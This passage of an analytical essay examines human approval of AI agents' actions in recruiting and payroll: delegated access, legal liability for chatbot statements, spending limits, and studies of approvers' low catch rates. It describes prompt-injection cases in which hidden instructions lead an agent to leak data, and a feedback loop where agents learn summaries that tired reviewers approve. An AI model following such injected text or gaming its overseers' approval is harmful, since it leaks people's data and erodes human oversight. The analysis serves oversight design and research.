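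Automating such a grant doesn't hand a material judgment to the agent either. The software applies a fixed rule, and the people who wrote the policy made the judgment. Automation also preserves separation of duties, as long as the agent can't edit the policy or the facts it relies on. The condition about facts is easy to miss in recruiting. If the agent enters a new employee's job title and the software uses that title to choose her permissions, the agent can indirectly approve its own request. The software should take the title from a record that the hiring manager has confirmed.

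*How to Stage Access-Recertification Agents Without Turning Reviews Into Rubber Stamps* (2026), a post on the blog Tugui's Notes, recommends a similar division for periodic reviews of existing access. Companies would first test the agent's recommendations against human decisions, then automate only reversible, low-risk cases. The post cites a vendor's claim that automation can cut approval times from days or weeks to minutes or seconds, but notes that nobody has independently confirmed it. It also describes software that shows reviewers whether more than 70% of an employee's peers have the same access. This comparison is useful but a poor substitute for a policy, because if most of the HR team already has too much access, excessive access will look normal.

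### Where the exception begins

A person should decide when a request falls outside the written policy, even if the difference looks small. For example, if an employee requests the right role for a year instead of the permitted three months, someone has to judge whether the task justifies the extra time. A person should also decide when the new role, combined with the employee's existing permissions, would let her complete a payment by herself. Changes to the policy or to the agent's own permissions need a person's decision too, because they affect every later request.

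A person should decide whether to grant any role that lets its holder give access to others, even if a policy lists that role. For example, Tenable's *5.3.5 (L1) Ensure approval is required for Privileged Role Administrator activation* recommends requiring approval each time someone activates that role in Microsoft's access system. The role's holder can manage assignments for every role, including the most powerful one. It could still look limited because it has no other privileged abilities, such as creating or updating users.

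It is harder to decide whether a person should approve read access, because nobody can undo the reading. A company could reasonably automate three months' access to one warehouse's overtime records but want a person to approve access to everyone's bank details. One approver may not be enough for the most dangerous grants. Saltzer and Schroeder described systems that delay a change to access rights for a day, or until a second person requests the same change. A one-day delay gives colleagues time to object, but it would be a poor choice when an engineer needs access to repair a failed payroll system.

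In the payroll example, once someone had set up the new employee's department code, the software could give her the reader role without asking anyone. The request for the administrator role would go to the payroll manager, who would probably want to know why the reader role had failed.

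## Why commitments to outsiders go to a person

If an agent opens the wrong account, an administrator can close it without asking anyone outside the company. A wrong salary in an offer letter is harder to correct because, once the candidate accepts, the company usually needs her agreement to change the figure or a legal reason not to honour the offer.

### Actual and apparent authority

An organisation needs people to negotiate and sign things for it. Lawyers call the organisation the principal and the person acting for it the agent, a much older use of the word than "AI agent". The Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of US case law, describes the agent as having "power to affect the principal's legal relations", subject to the principal's control (quoted in Desai, 2026).

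An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has allowed. For example, a company might let its HR manager offer salaries of up to $70,000. She has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes that she may act for the company. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* gives the example of a bar manager who tells a drinks distributor that she can agree to new products on the bar's behalf. The outsider's belief generally has to rest on something the principal did, such as giving the agent a manager's job.

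If an HR manager offers a candidate a $75,000 salary that exceeds her authorized limit, the company may have to pay it, because the candidate knows the manager's title but not her limit. The company can discipline the manager, but the limit doesn't protect it from an outsider who had no reason to know about it.

Software has neither kind of authority in the strict sense, because only a person can be a legal agent, and the law treats companies, but not programs, as persons. Cripps' *Artificial acceptance*, a law firm's commentary, describes an AI system as an instrument through which its user acts. This can leave a company that uses AI with fewer defences. If an employee makes a wild promise, her employer can sometimes argue that she had no authority to make it. That argument is hard to apply to a tool, so the company would probably have to argue that there was a mistake.

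### Contracts that no person reviewed

Section 14 of the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for US states, allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. The official comments explain that the necessary intention comes from how people program and use the machine. The drafters mostly had preset programs in mind, but they foresaw software that could act "autonomously, and not just automatically" and expected courts to interpret the definition to include it. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* uses the same wording.

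The UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted a similar model law in July 2024 and published it with a guide for governments (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 5, a contract isn't invalid solely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 attributes a system's action to whoever the parties' agreed procedure specifies or, if there is no such procedure, to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Based on these factors, the actions of a company's recruiting agent would normally be attributed to the company, even if the agent runs on another firm's platform.

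Neither text requires a person to approve anything. A manager who reads the offer letter can stop the company from making a valid offer it doesn't want, though her review doesn't make the offer any more valid.

### Mistakes and unexpected actions

Under section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an individual who makes an error while dealing with a company's electronic agent can avoid the effect of that error, but only if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must also report the error promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it. A candidate who clicked "accept" by accident could use this rule, unless the company's website had shown her a confirmation screen.

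The company has no matching right when its own agent makes the error. It has to rely on the general law of mistake, unless the two sides had agreed on a way to detect errors. Suppose a background-check vendor had agreed to phone before processing more than 20 checks. If the agent ordered 400 instead of one and the vendor didn't phone, the company could cancel the order, provided it had followed its own part of the procedure.

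UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of its system's output. Article 8, which is optional for countries, makes an exception if the business could not reasonably have expected the system's action and the other side knew or should have known this. A junior clerk whom the agent offers $650,000 instead of $65,000 should realise that something is wrong, but if it offers her $72,000, she probably won't, and the company may have to pay $7,000 a year more than it intended. The exception therefore helps least with plausible mistakes. A manager who knows the budget could catch the $72,000 before the letter goes out.

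### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A company may also have to pay for a chatbot's statement that never became a contract, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still claim the reduced rate by completing a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to a page with the opposite rule, which excluded requests made after the trip.

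Moffatt paid C$794.98 for the outbound flight and, five days later, C$845.38 for the return. An employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way. Moffatt applied for a refund on 17 November, well within the 90 days. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The two sides could not agree.

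Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. It added that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website. It also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal the relevant part.

Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called the first argument "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He considered the chatbot part of the website and the airline responsible for everything on the site. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

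Rivers found that Air Canada had committed negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care but had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, for a total of $812.02.

The Air Canada decision has limited weight. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons notes that it affects only that case. Air Canada also did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have been a language model.

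### Disputes in 2025 and 2026

A German court has since reached a similar conclusion. HÄRTING's *A chatbot gone astray* reports on a judgment of 12 May 2026 from the Higher Regional Court of Hamm. The chatbot on a beauty treatment company's website had falsely described the company's two managing directors as specialists in aesthetic medicine, and the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, but allowed an appeal because the question was new.

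As of June 2026, DLA Piper was not aware of a similar US ruling. But a 2025 California law bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". They can still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable.

A Chinese court, by contrast, sided with the developer of a chatbot that had promised a user money. Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, describes how a man named Liang asked the chatbot about universities and received the wrong location for a campus. When he objected, the chatbot promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court ruled that an AI system cannot make legally recognised expressions of intent, so the chatbot's output was not a binding offer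 from the developer. It also found that the developer had done enough by warning users about errors.

Rivers and the Hangzhou court both refused to treat a chatbot as a legal person, but Rivers concluded that the chatbot's words were the airline's, while the Hangzhou court concluded that nobody had made a promise. The facts may explain much of the difference. Moffatt asked an airline about its own fares, whereas few people would expect a developer to bet 100,000 yuan on the location of a campus. Liang would probably also have lost under UNCITRAL's optional exception. A candidate who receives a plausible salary offer from an employer's own recruiting agent is in a position much closer to Moffatt's.

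In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon sued over the AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon filed the suit in November 2025, partly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and won a preliminary injunction. A federal appeals court lifted the injunction on 4 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court reasoned that the law "contemplates access by a person" (Ballard Spahr, 2026). On this view, the user accesses Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, as EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* explains.

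That fits the idea that software is its user's tool, but the court did not decide who must pay if the assistant orders the wrong item. Retail Insight Network reports that the judges limited the ruling to the evidence before them and set no broader rule on liability for AI agents.

### Four commitments from the recruiting workflow

The commitments in the recruiting workflow differ in how easily the company can withdraw them. The table starts with the easiest.

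| Commitment | How the company can withdraw it | What the outsider may already have done |
|---|---|---|
| Interview slot | Apologise and suggest another time | Taken a day off or bought a train ticket |
| Salary figure in an email | Correct it before the candidate relies on it | Turned down another employer |
| Order for a background check | Cancel under the vendor's terms | Contacted the candidate's current employer |
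| Signed offer | Get the candidate's agreement or find a legal ground | Resigned from her job |

Whether a salary figure is a commitment depends on the wording. "The range for this post is $60,000 to $70,000" only gives information, while "we would like to offer you $72,000" may be an offer. An agent answering a candidate's question could easily move from the first kind of statement to the second. Even a figure that isn't an offer could lead to a claim like Moffatt's if it is wrong and the candidate relies on it.

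The price of the background check, which may be only $40, is a poor measure of the harm it can do. If the agent orders it too early and the vendor phones the candidate's current employer, her manager learns that she is looking for another job, and cancelling the order doesn't change that.

Withdrawing a signed offer does much more harm once the candidate has resigned from her current job. Suppose she earns $5,000 a month and needs four months to find other work. The company can withdraw the offer in a minute, but she loses $20,000, and her old employer doesn't have to take her back. The company may not know whether she has resigned, so the agent can't tell how reversible the offer still is. Legal systems differ on how much of her loss the company must cover, and where employers can dismiss staff at will, she may have no right to the job itself.

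Rivers took his test for negligent misrepresentation from *Queen v. Cognos* (1993), in which Canada's Supreme Court held an employer liable for what a manager had said in a job interview. The manager had described a project without saying that its funding was not yet approved. The applicant left a secure job to work on the project and later lost his new one.

The company can reduce the risk by making the offer conditional and advising the candidate not to resign until it confirms that her checks are complete. She will then rely on that confirmation, so a person should approve it as carefully as the offer.

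### How agent software handles payments and messages

Developers can require a person's approval before an agent uses a tool. Cloudflare recommends confirmation only for actions with meaningful consequences, such as payments, emails and data changes, but leaves the choice to the developer. In one of its designs, the developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the agent tries to use it, the software records the exact action and pauses until someone approves it.

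If a company required approval for every use of its "send email" tool, a manager would have to approve every rescheduled interview as well as every offer. It would do better to build separate tools for scheduling messages and offers, require approval only for the offer tool, and give the agent no other way to write to candidates.

Cloudflare also recommends a time limit, after which the software escalates or rejects the request, so silence never counts as approval. One of its examples waits seven days for someone to approve an expense, which could be long enough to lose a candidate. Another sends a reminder after four hours and escalates after 24, which would suit an offer letter better.

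OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules let users authorise some commitments in advance. In OpenAI's example of a London trip, one confirmation covers all the reservations, and Claude Code users can choose which actions always require approval. But Roitman's handbook requires confirmation for every purchase and email.

An agent can accept a vendor's terms with the same click that places an order, so the acceptance is easy to overlook. Cripps thinks the user must honour terms the AI accepts, even if the user never saw them, provided the vendor took reasonable steps to disclose them and the terms are lawful. A manager who approves a $40 background check should therefore also see whether the terms let the vendor keep the candidate's data or renew the contract automatically. Alternatively, the company could approve the vendor's terms once and let the agent order only under those terms.

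### Why a spending limit may work better than a prompt

Companies have long let employees buy supplies up to a fixed amount without asking, and decades ago they began letting software make similar purchases. In an example from the official comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a carmaker's computer orders parts within preset limits, and the supplier's computer confirms the order and processes the shipment, with no human review on either side. UNCITRAL's guide reports that businesses mainly used automated contracting for routine, low-risk transactions and under agreed frameworks such as online platforms.

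A spending limit can also protect a company better than an approval prompt. If an agent tried to order 400 background checks at $40 each, a distracted administrator might approve the $16,000 bill. A limit of $200 a day would stop the agent after five checks, even if it was confident or had been deceived. The limit also takes none of the administrator's time.

The company has to limit what the agent can order as well as what it can pay. A card with a $200 limit would block a larger payment, but the company could still owe $16,000 if the vendor bills by invoice. The limit also has to apply to the total, not to each order separately.

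The comparison with employees is imperfect, since employees respect their spending limits partly because they could lose their jobs, and AI agents face no such threat. Kolt (2026) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling human agents, might not work for AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. The purchasing system should therefore refuse any order above the limit, which protects the company even if the vendor doesn't know about the limit.

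The company could also state in its contract with the vendor that orders above $200 need a named person's confirmation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for businesses that use automated systems to make contracts. The May version was a working draft that the European Law Institute had not yet approved.

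### Promises and admissions have no price

A spending limit doesn't stop an agent from making commitments that require no spending. An agent with a budget of zero could still tell a candidate that she can work from home permanently, or promise to hold the post open until she finishes a course. Air Canada's chatbot didn't spend anything either. The company could count each promise towards the limit at an estimated cost, but someone would have to judge what permanent home working is worth, and the limit was supposed to make such judgments unnecessary.

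Limiting what the agent may write about works better than checking free text for promises. The agent could fill in the time and place in an approved interview message, while anything about pay, working conditions or a start date would go to a manager. Software can enforce a fixed template more reliably than it can judge whether "I'm sure we can sort something out on salary" is a commitment or just politeness.

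Admissions are harder to control. Suppose a rejected applicant asks for an explanation and the agent replies that the system marked her down for a career break. She could use that reply as evidence in a discrimination claim. The company can't forbid the agent to mention career breaks, because UK employers must tell applicants which factors contributed to an automated rejection. A person should check that the explanation is true and complete before the agent sends it. A false explanation could harm the company by admitting something that never happened, or mislead the applicant about why she was rejected.

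Air Canada could not practically have had an employee approve every answer its chatbot gave. Yet if 10,000 travellers had received the same wrong answer and each had lost as much as Moffatt, the damages would have come to about $6.5 million. The airline could instead have had someone approve the wording of its refund policy once and made the chatbot quote it. A recruiting agent could answer routine questions about holidays and benefits in the same way. But a company sends only one or two offer letters for each post, so a manager has time to read them all.

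## Do people notice a bad request when they approve it?

A manager who has time to read every offer letter can still approve a wrong one. The invented figures for the recruiting workflow were based on a reviewer catching 80% of wrong actions. In a trial published by Anthropic in August 2026, people caught 13.6%.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

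The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only six that they had refused.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If either the testers or auto mode could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, six more than auto mode alone. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to spot too, so a company may gain little by adding routine human approval after an automatic check.

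Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' later rate is close to the 3% of all prompts that Claude Code's users refuse in ordinary work, so by the end of a long session testers may hardly have distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different people doing different work. The drop may also partly reflect which testers got through 50 prompts, since they may have been the ones who approved quickly from the start.

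It could be worth asking even a reviewer this inattentive about a dangerous permission. Using the earlier figures for the administrator account, asking costs $15, while a reviewer with a 13.6% chance of catching a mistake prevents about $400 of expected loss, and one with a 5% chance prevents $150. But a check that caught 89% of mistakes would prevent about $2,700, so the company shouldn't rely on the reviewer alone.

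### Why the real figure may be higher

Anthropic stood to benefit from a low score for people, since it published the trial when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers were not risking their own projects, and some may have assumed that a test environment would contain any damage. Anthropic reports how many dangerous commands each side stopped, but not how many harmless ones, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

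Willison, who is not connected with the trial, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. But he points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hostile instructions hidden in content the agent reads. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded. Willison's counterexample is a software package with instructions to download some files before running its tests, using a helper program that secretly steals data. A human approver would probably miss this too, because the command looks like routine preparation.

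People did better in two experiments outside Anthropic. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to review an agent's requests in email, document and procurement tasks, which are much closer to the recruiting workflow than the game is. Each volunteer saw one of four types of prompt, and the table shows the result for the plainest.

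| Study | Share of requests that were bad | Share of bad requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, 20 volunteers with a plain prompt | 50% | 45% |
| Wauters, players of a game | About 34% | About 66% |

The studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but one likely reason is that people look harder when they expect to find a bad request. The players knew the game was testing them, and the volunteers saw a bad request half the time. A payroll manager might find that one request in a hundred or fewer is bad, which is closer to Anthropic's trial. She would also know her own system better than a paid tester knows a test environment, so she could catch well over 13.6% of bad requests.

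Reviewers need to approve safe requests as well as catch threats. In the game, about 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked one routine command, which clears out old files before a new build, 45% of the time. An administrator that cautious would leave many new employees without the access they need.

### Figures from ordinary use

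Anthropic's production data come from real use, but they are harder to interpret. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's prompts in August, up from 93% in March. They may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer objectionable actions.

Anthropic compared flagged sessions only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. It found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A grading model scored the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, and "serious" meant at least 7, such as deleting rows from a live database. The rate was higher in manually approved sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

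These percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag, as well as how many harmful sessions occur. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, including 24 seriously harmful ones. If the systems flagged all the harmful sessions, and flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto sessions in total, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto sessions would be harmful, even though the two modes were equally safe. Auto mode sessions run longer, so the systems might well flag more of them. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to publish the rate of harm across all sessions in each mode.

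The 6.3% for manual sessions may also partly reflect harm from actions that nobody reviewed. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

None of these figures concern judgments about people. A programmer can often see that a dangerous command will delete or leak something, but a wrongful rejection of a job applicant looks just like a justified one. Recruiters' expertise might help them tell the difference, but the experiments in which reviewers followed biased hiring advice give little reason to expect that.

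### Causes of missed requests

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from having to approve many requests. The fall from 17% to 5% fits this pattern. But testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in their sessions, so fatigue from that session can explain only a small part of the failures. Many testers may already have been in the habit of approving requests, or may never have expected a prompt to matter.

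A second cause is automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's suggestions. A Drexel University professor quoted by Inc. Russia points out that an AI system may work reliably for months, which teaches employees that checking rarely changes the result. When the system fails, their employer still expects them to step in and take responsibility. Dell'Acqua's recruiters seem to have learned the same thing, as they made less effort with the better AI.

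Paying people to be right may do little to correct the bias. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments, published in July 2026, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions with deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI. Accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while people's confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for correct answers and penalties for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. An AI that is always wrong is an extreme case, but participants could always say they didn't know instead of following it.

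Sometimes the approver is attentive but the prompt doesn't contain enough information for her to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it named a script without describing what the script would do.

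In an office example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called "report". The agent then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name look fine, so the approver can see the problem only by connecting the file with an earlier step. A recruiting agent could similarly ask to send a background-check vendor a "candidate summary" that contains the candidate's medical history.

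Information also has to be where the approver will look. In Wauters' game, the command players missed most often ran a script with a harmless-sounding name, and they approved it 65% of the time. A log just above the prompt showed the script's contents, including an instruction to send data to an outside server.

Approvers may also lack time. *Inc. Russia* reports Anthropic's estimate that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything her agents produce. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust, because they may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver.

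### When reviewing wears away the skill to review

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge identified an "irony of automation". The more an automated system can do, the less its operator practises the work and follows what is happening. The operator is therefore least prepared to take over when the system fails, which is when her help matters most. A recruiter who has read thousands of applications may notice that a ranking looks odd. After three years of approving an AI agent's shortlists, she might miss it, and a colleague who started after the agent was introduced may never have learned to spot it.

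In their August 2026 position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi conclude that when people supervise AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own tasks while checking the agent's plan, its tools and the possible consequences of each step, so they take shortcuts, such as trusting fluent writing or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Their critical skills fade with disuse, and they then need the shortcuts even more.

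The paper also describes a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as evidence of success and train on them, a tired reviewer's quick "yes" rewards whatever the agent showed her. Over many rounds, the agent could learn to write confident, simplified summaries that people approve without much thought, even if no developer intended this.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is still running. They partly agree with critics who want better explanations and logs, but argue that using agents weakens the abilities people need to make use of such explanations and logs. They also doubt that training agents on people's preferences will solve the problem, because users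 tend to prefer fluent, confident answers even when these make them less sceptical.

The argument is plausible, but some parts have better support than others. Anthropic's trial shows that people can miss dangerous requests, and suggests they may miss more as a session goes on. Each person took part in only one session, so the trial can't show whether months of approving requests make people less skilled. To argue that they could, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other kinds of automation, users' own reports, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing essays is very different from reviewing payroll requests. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the feedback loop could happen, but they don't demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

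### Do fewer, larger questions get better answers?

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual prompts. This gap could arise even if users pay no more attention to plans, because a plan can contain many choices. If a user objected to each choice independently 3% of the time, she would reject 39% of plans containing about 16 choices. The gap alone is therefore not a good reason for a company to replace many small approvals with a few large ones.

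Users may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds or want a different style of solution, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean they caught a bad plan. Anthropic's trial didn't measure how often people would find a dangerous step hidden in a plan, because nobody hid one.

People can also defer to an agent on large questions. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested whether experts keep the important decisions for themselves. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) summarises the trial. Fifty experienced analysts used an AI agent to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms, and had to make four choices about method, such as how to measure productivity. For each choice, a coin flip decided which of two reasonable options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The analysts chose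 that option 86% of the time.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. But the result matters for choices between two good finalists, where a random preference in the agent could decide who gets the job. The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 54% of analysts recommended expanding the programme when the agent favoured expansion, compared with 36% when it did not. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. Similarly, a manager could choose freely among five finalists whom the agent's earlier choices had put in front of her.

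Larger questions can also make problems harder to notice. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that people can often judge a concrete case more easily than they can state a general rule. In their example, someone realises that refunds need human approval only after an agent has processed the first four-figure one. A recruiter might likewise approve a plan to "rank by relevant job titles" and see what is wrong with it only when she reads about the field hospital.

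A company still has good reasons to ask fewer questions, since each one takes time and testers did worst after seeing many. It should show the manager a few concrete cases alongside any plan, such as two applicants just below the cut-off, and set limits that keep the agent to what the manager approved. Mitchell and colleagues note that experienced developers tend to assume an agent will do what its plan says.

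### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues list remedies in six categories, from adding deliberate pauses to redesigning the reviewer's job, but did not test any of them. The most direct evidence comes from Hossain and colleagues, who tested changes to the approval prompt. Volunteers approved 55% of bad requests with the plain prompt, and 32.5% when they also saw the exact action, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. The rate fell to 24.2% when the prompt connected those facts in a statement of consequences, for example that the attachment came from raw invoices and would go to the auditor. This last improvement is uncertain because the statistical range includes no effect. Each version had only 20 volunteers, and the statement of consequences didn't help more than the log when the problem depended on several linked steps.

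The prompt that stated the consequences also took people longer and led them to refuse more harmless requests. Suppose ten of 1,000 requests are bad and people behave as they did in the experiment. Compared with people shown the plain prompt, those shown the consequences would catch about three more bad requests, but they would also refuse about 58 more harmless ones and take almost five more hours. A company might accept the extra time and refusals for administrator accounts but not for interview emails.

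Asking people to judge before they see the AI's view has weaker support than its popularity suggests. In Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial, some analysts stated a preference before the agent argued for a choice. They switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other choice, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. If agreement and disagreement were equally common, these analysts ended up with the agent's choice about 77% of the time, against 86% overall. That difference is modest, and analysts who volunteered a view may have been more confident to begin with.

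For access requests, though, the error can be easier to notice if the approver first writes down what access is needed. If the payroll manager writes "read warehouse records" before she sees the agent's request for the administrator role, software can flag the mismatch. In hiring, making a judgment first would take up most of the time that the agent saves.

A company can plant known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, to see whether a reviewer catches them. Anthropic's trial was itself a planted test, so the method works as a measurement, but whether it makes reviewers more careful is unknown. People did better in the two experiments where bad requests were common, which is consistent with the idea that expecting errors improves attention. Measuring one reviewer accurately would take a long time, because even a manager who caught ten planted requests out of ten could plausibly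 have a true catch rate as low as 74%. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that staff may learn to do well on the measure without reviewing better.

Rotation should help if fatigue is the main problem. But in Anthropic's trial, even perfect rotation would only have kept testers at their early rate of rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands. Rotation might help more over months if alternating between approving shortlists and reading applications unaided maintains a recruiter's skills, but none of these experiments ran long enough to test this.

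Of these remedies, a required written reason is the least convincing evidence of independent thought. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. An employer that relies on written reasons to show that an official decided independently could therefore be recording the agent's reasoning under the official's name, even if nobody intends to deceive. Having to write reasons might still make people think harder, but this trial didn't compare analysts who had to give reasons with analysts who didn't.

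### An experiment on access requests and applications

An employer could answer the question for office work by applying Anthropic's method to real approvers over several months. For access requests, the employer could randomly divide its administrators into three groups. The first would approve requests one at a time. The second would see the same requests grouped into one plan for each new employee, and the third would write down the role the employee needs before seeing the agent's proposal. About one request in 100 would be a planted mistake, such as an administrator role for someone who only needs to read records, and the system would never carry it out.

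Comparing the first two groups would show whether larger questions help, because both would contain the same mistakes. The employer should count wrongly refused requests and total time as well as mistakes caught. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) similarly measures, with simulated agents, how much useful work gets done and how much overreach people block. Running an automatic check on the same requests would show what the administrators add to it.

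A trial would need about 120 planted requests in each group, which means about 36,000 requests in total, to detect an increase from 15% to 30% in the share of mistakes caught. A company that handles 2,400 requests a year would take fifteen years to reach that total, and the trial would need more if administrators differ widely in how careful they are. Several large employers would have to run it together, or a vendor of access software could run it across its customers. To test Bainbridge's irony, they could also have every administrator handle a few requests without the agent at the start and end of the trial, and check whether those who had spent the trial approving requests had become worse at handling them.

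In hiring, the planted cases would be fictitious applications. Some would clearly meet the criteria but have a low score, and others would lack a required qualification but have a high one. Half of the recruiters would see the scores from the start, and the rest would see them only after recording a view. The employer would remove the fictitious applicants before sending invitations so that they didn't displace real ones. This would measure only whether recruiters notice a clear mistake, not whether they choose better employees than the agent does. Staff should know in advance that some cases are tests, and their managers should not see individual results, because recruiters who fear for their jobs may reject fewer applicants regardless of what is in the applications.

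## Can a model tell which decisions to hand back?

A manager can refuse a bad request only if the agent makes one. Unless someone has decided in advance which actions need approval, the agent has to recognise for itself that it is about to make a material judgment. It can fail in four ways:

- It does not see that it is making a decision. An agent told to book interviews with the top twelve candidates may treat this as scheduling, although it ends 388 other applications.
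- It misjudges the stakes. It knows that it is choosing a payroll role, but treats "administrator" as a routine setting.
- It is wrongly confident. It knows that the salary in an offer matters, but takes the figure from last year's pay scale without checking for a newer one.
- It sees all this and carries on, because the new employee starts on Monday and an answer might not come until Tuesday.

Each failure needs a different remedy. Calibrating an agent's confidence better won't help if it never noticed the decision, and explaining the stakes at greater length will do little if it already understands them. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution both ask models to judge when to check with a person, but only measurements can show how well models do this.

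### How often Claude stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. As tasks became harder, Claude's questions increased faster than users' interruptions. Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

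This suggests that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But a difficult task is not always a consequential one. An agent that asked a person only about difficult steps would ask before repairing a complicated spreadsheet formula, which is usually harmless, but would email 388 rejections without asking because sending them is easy.

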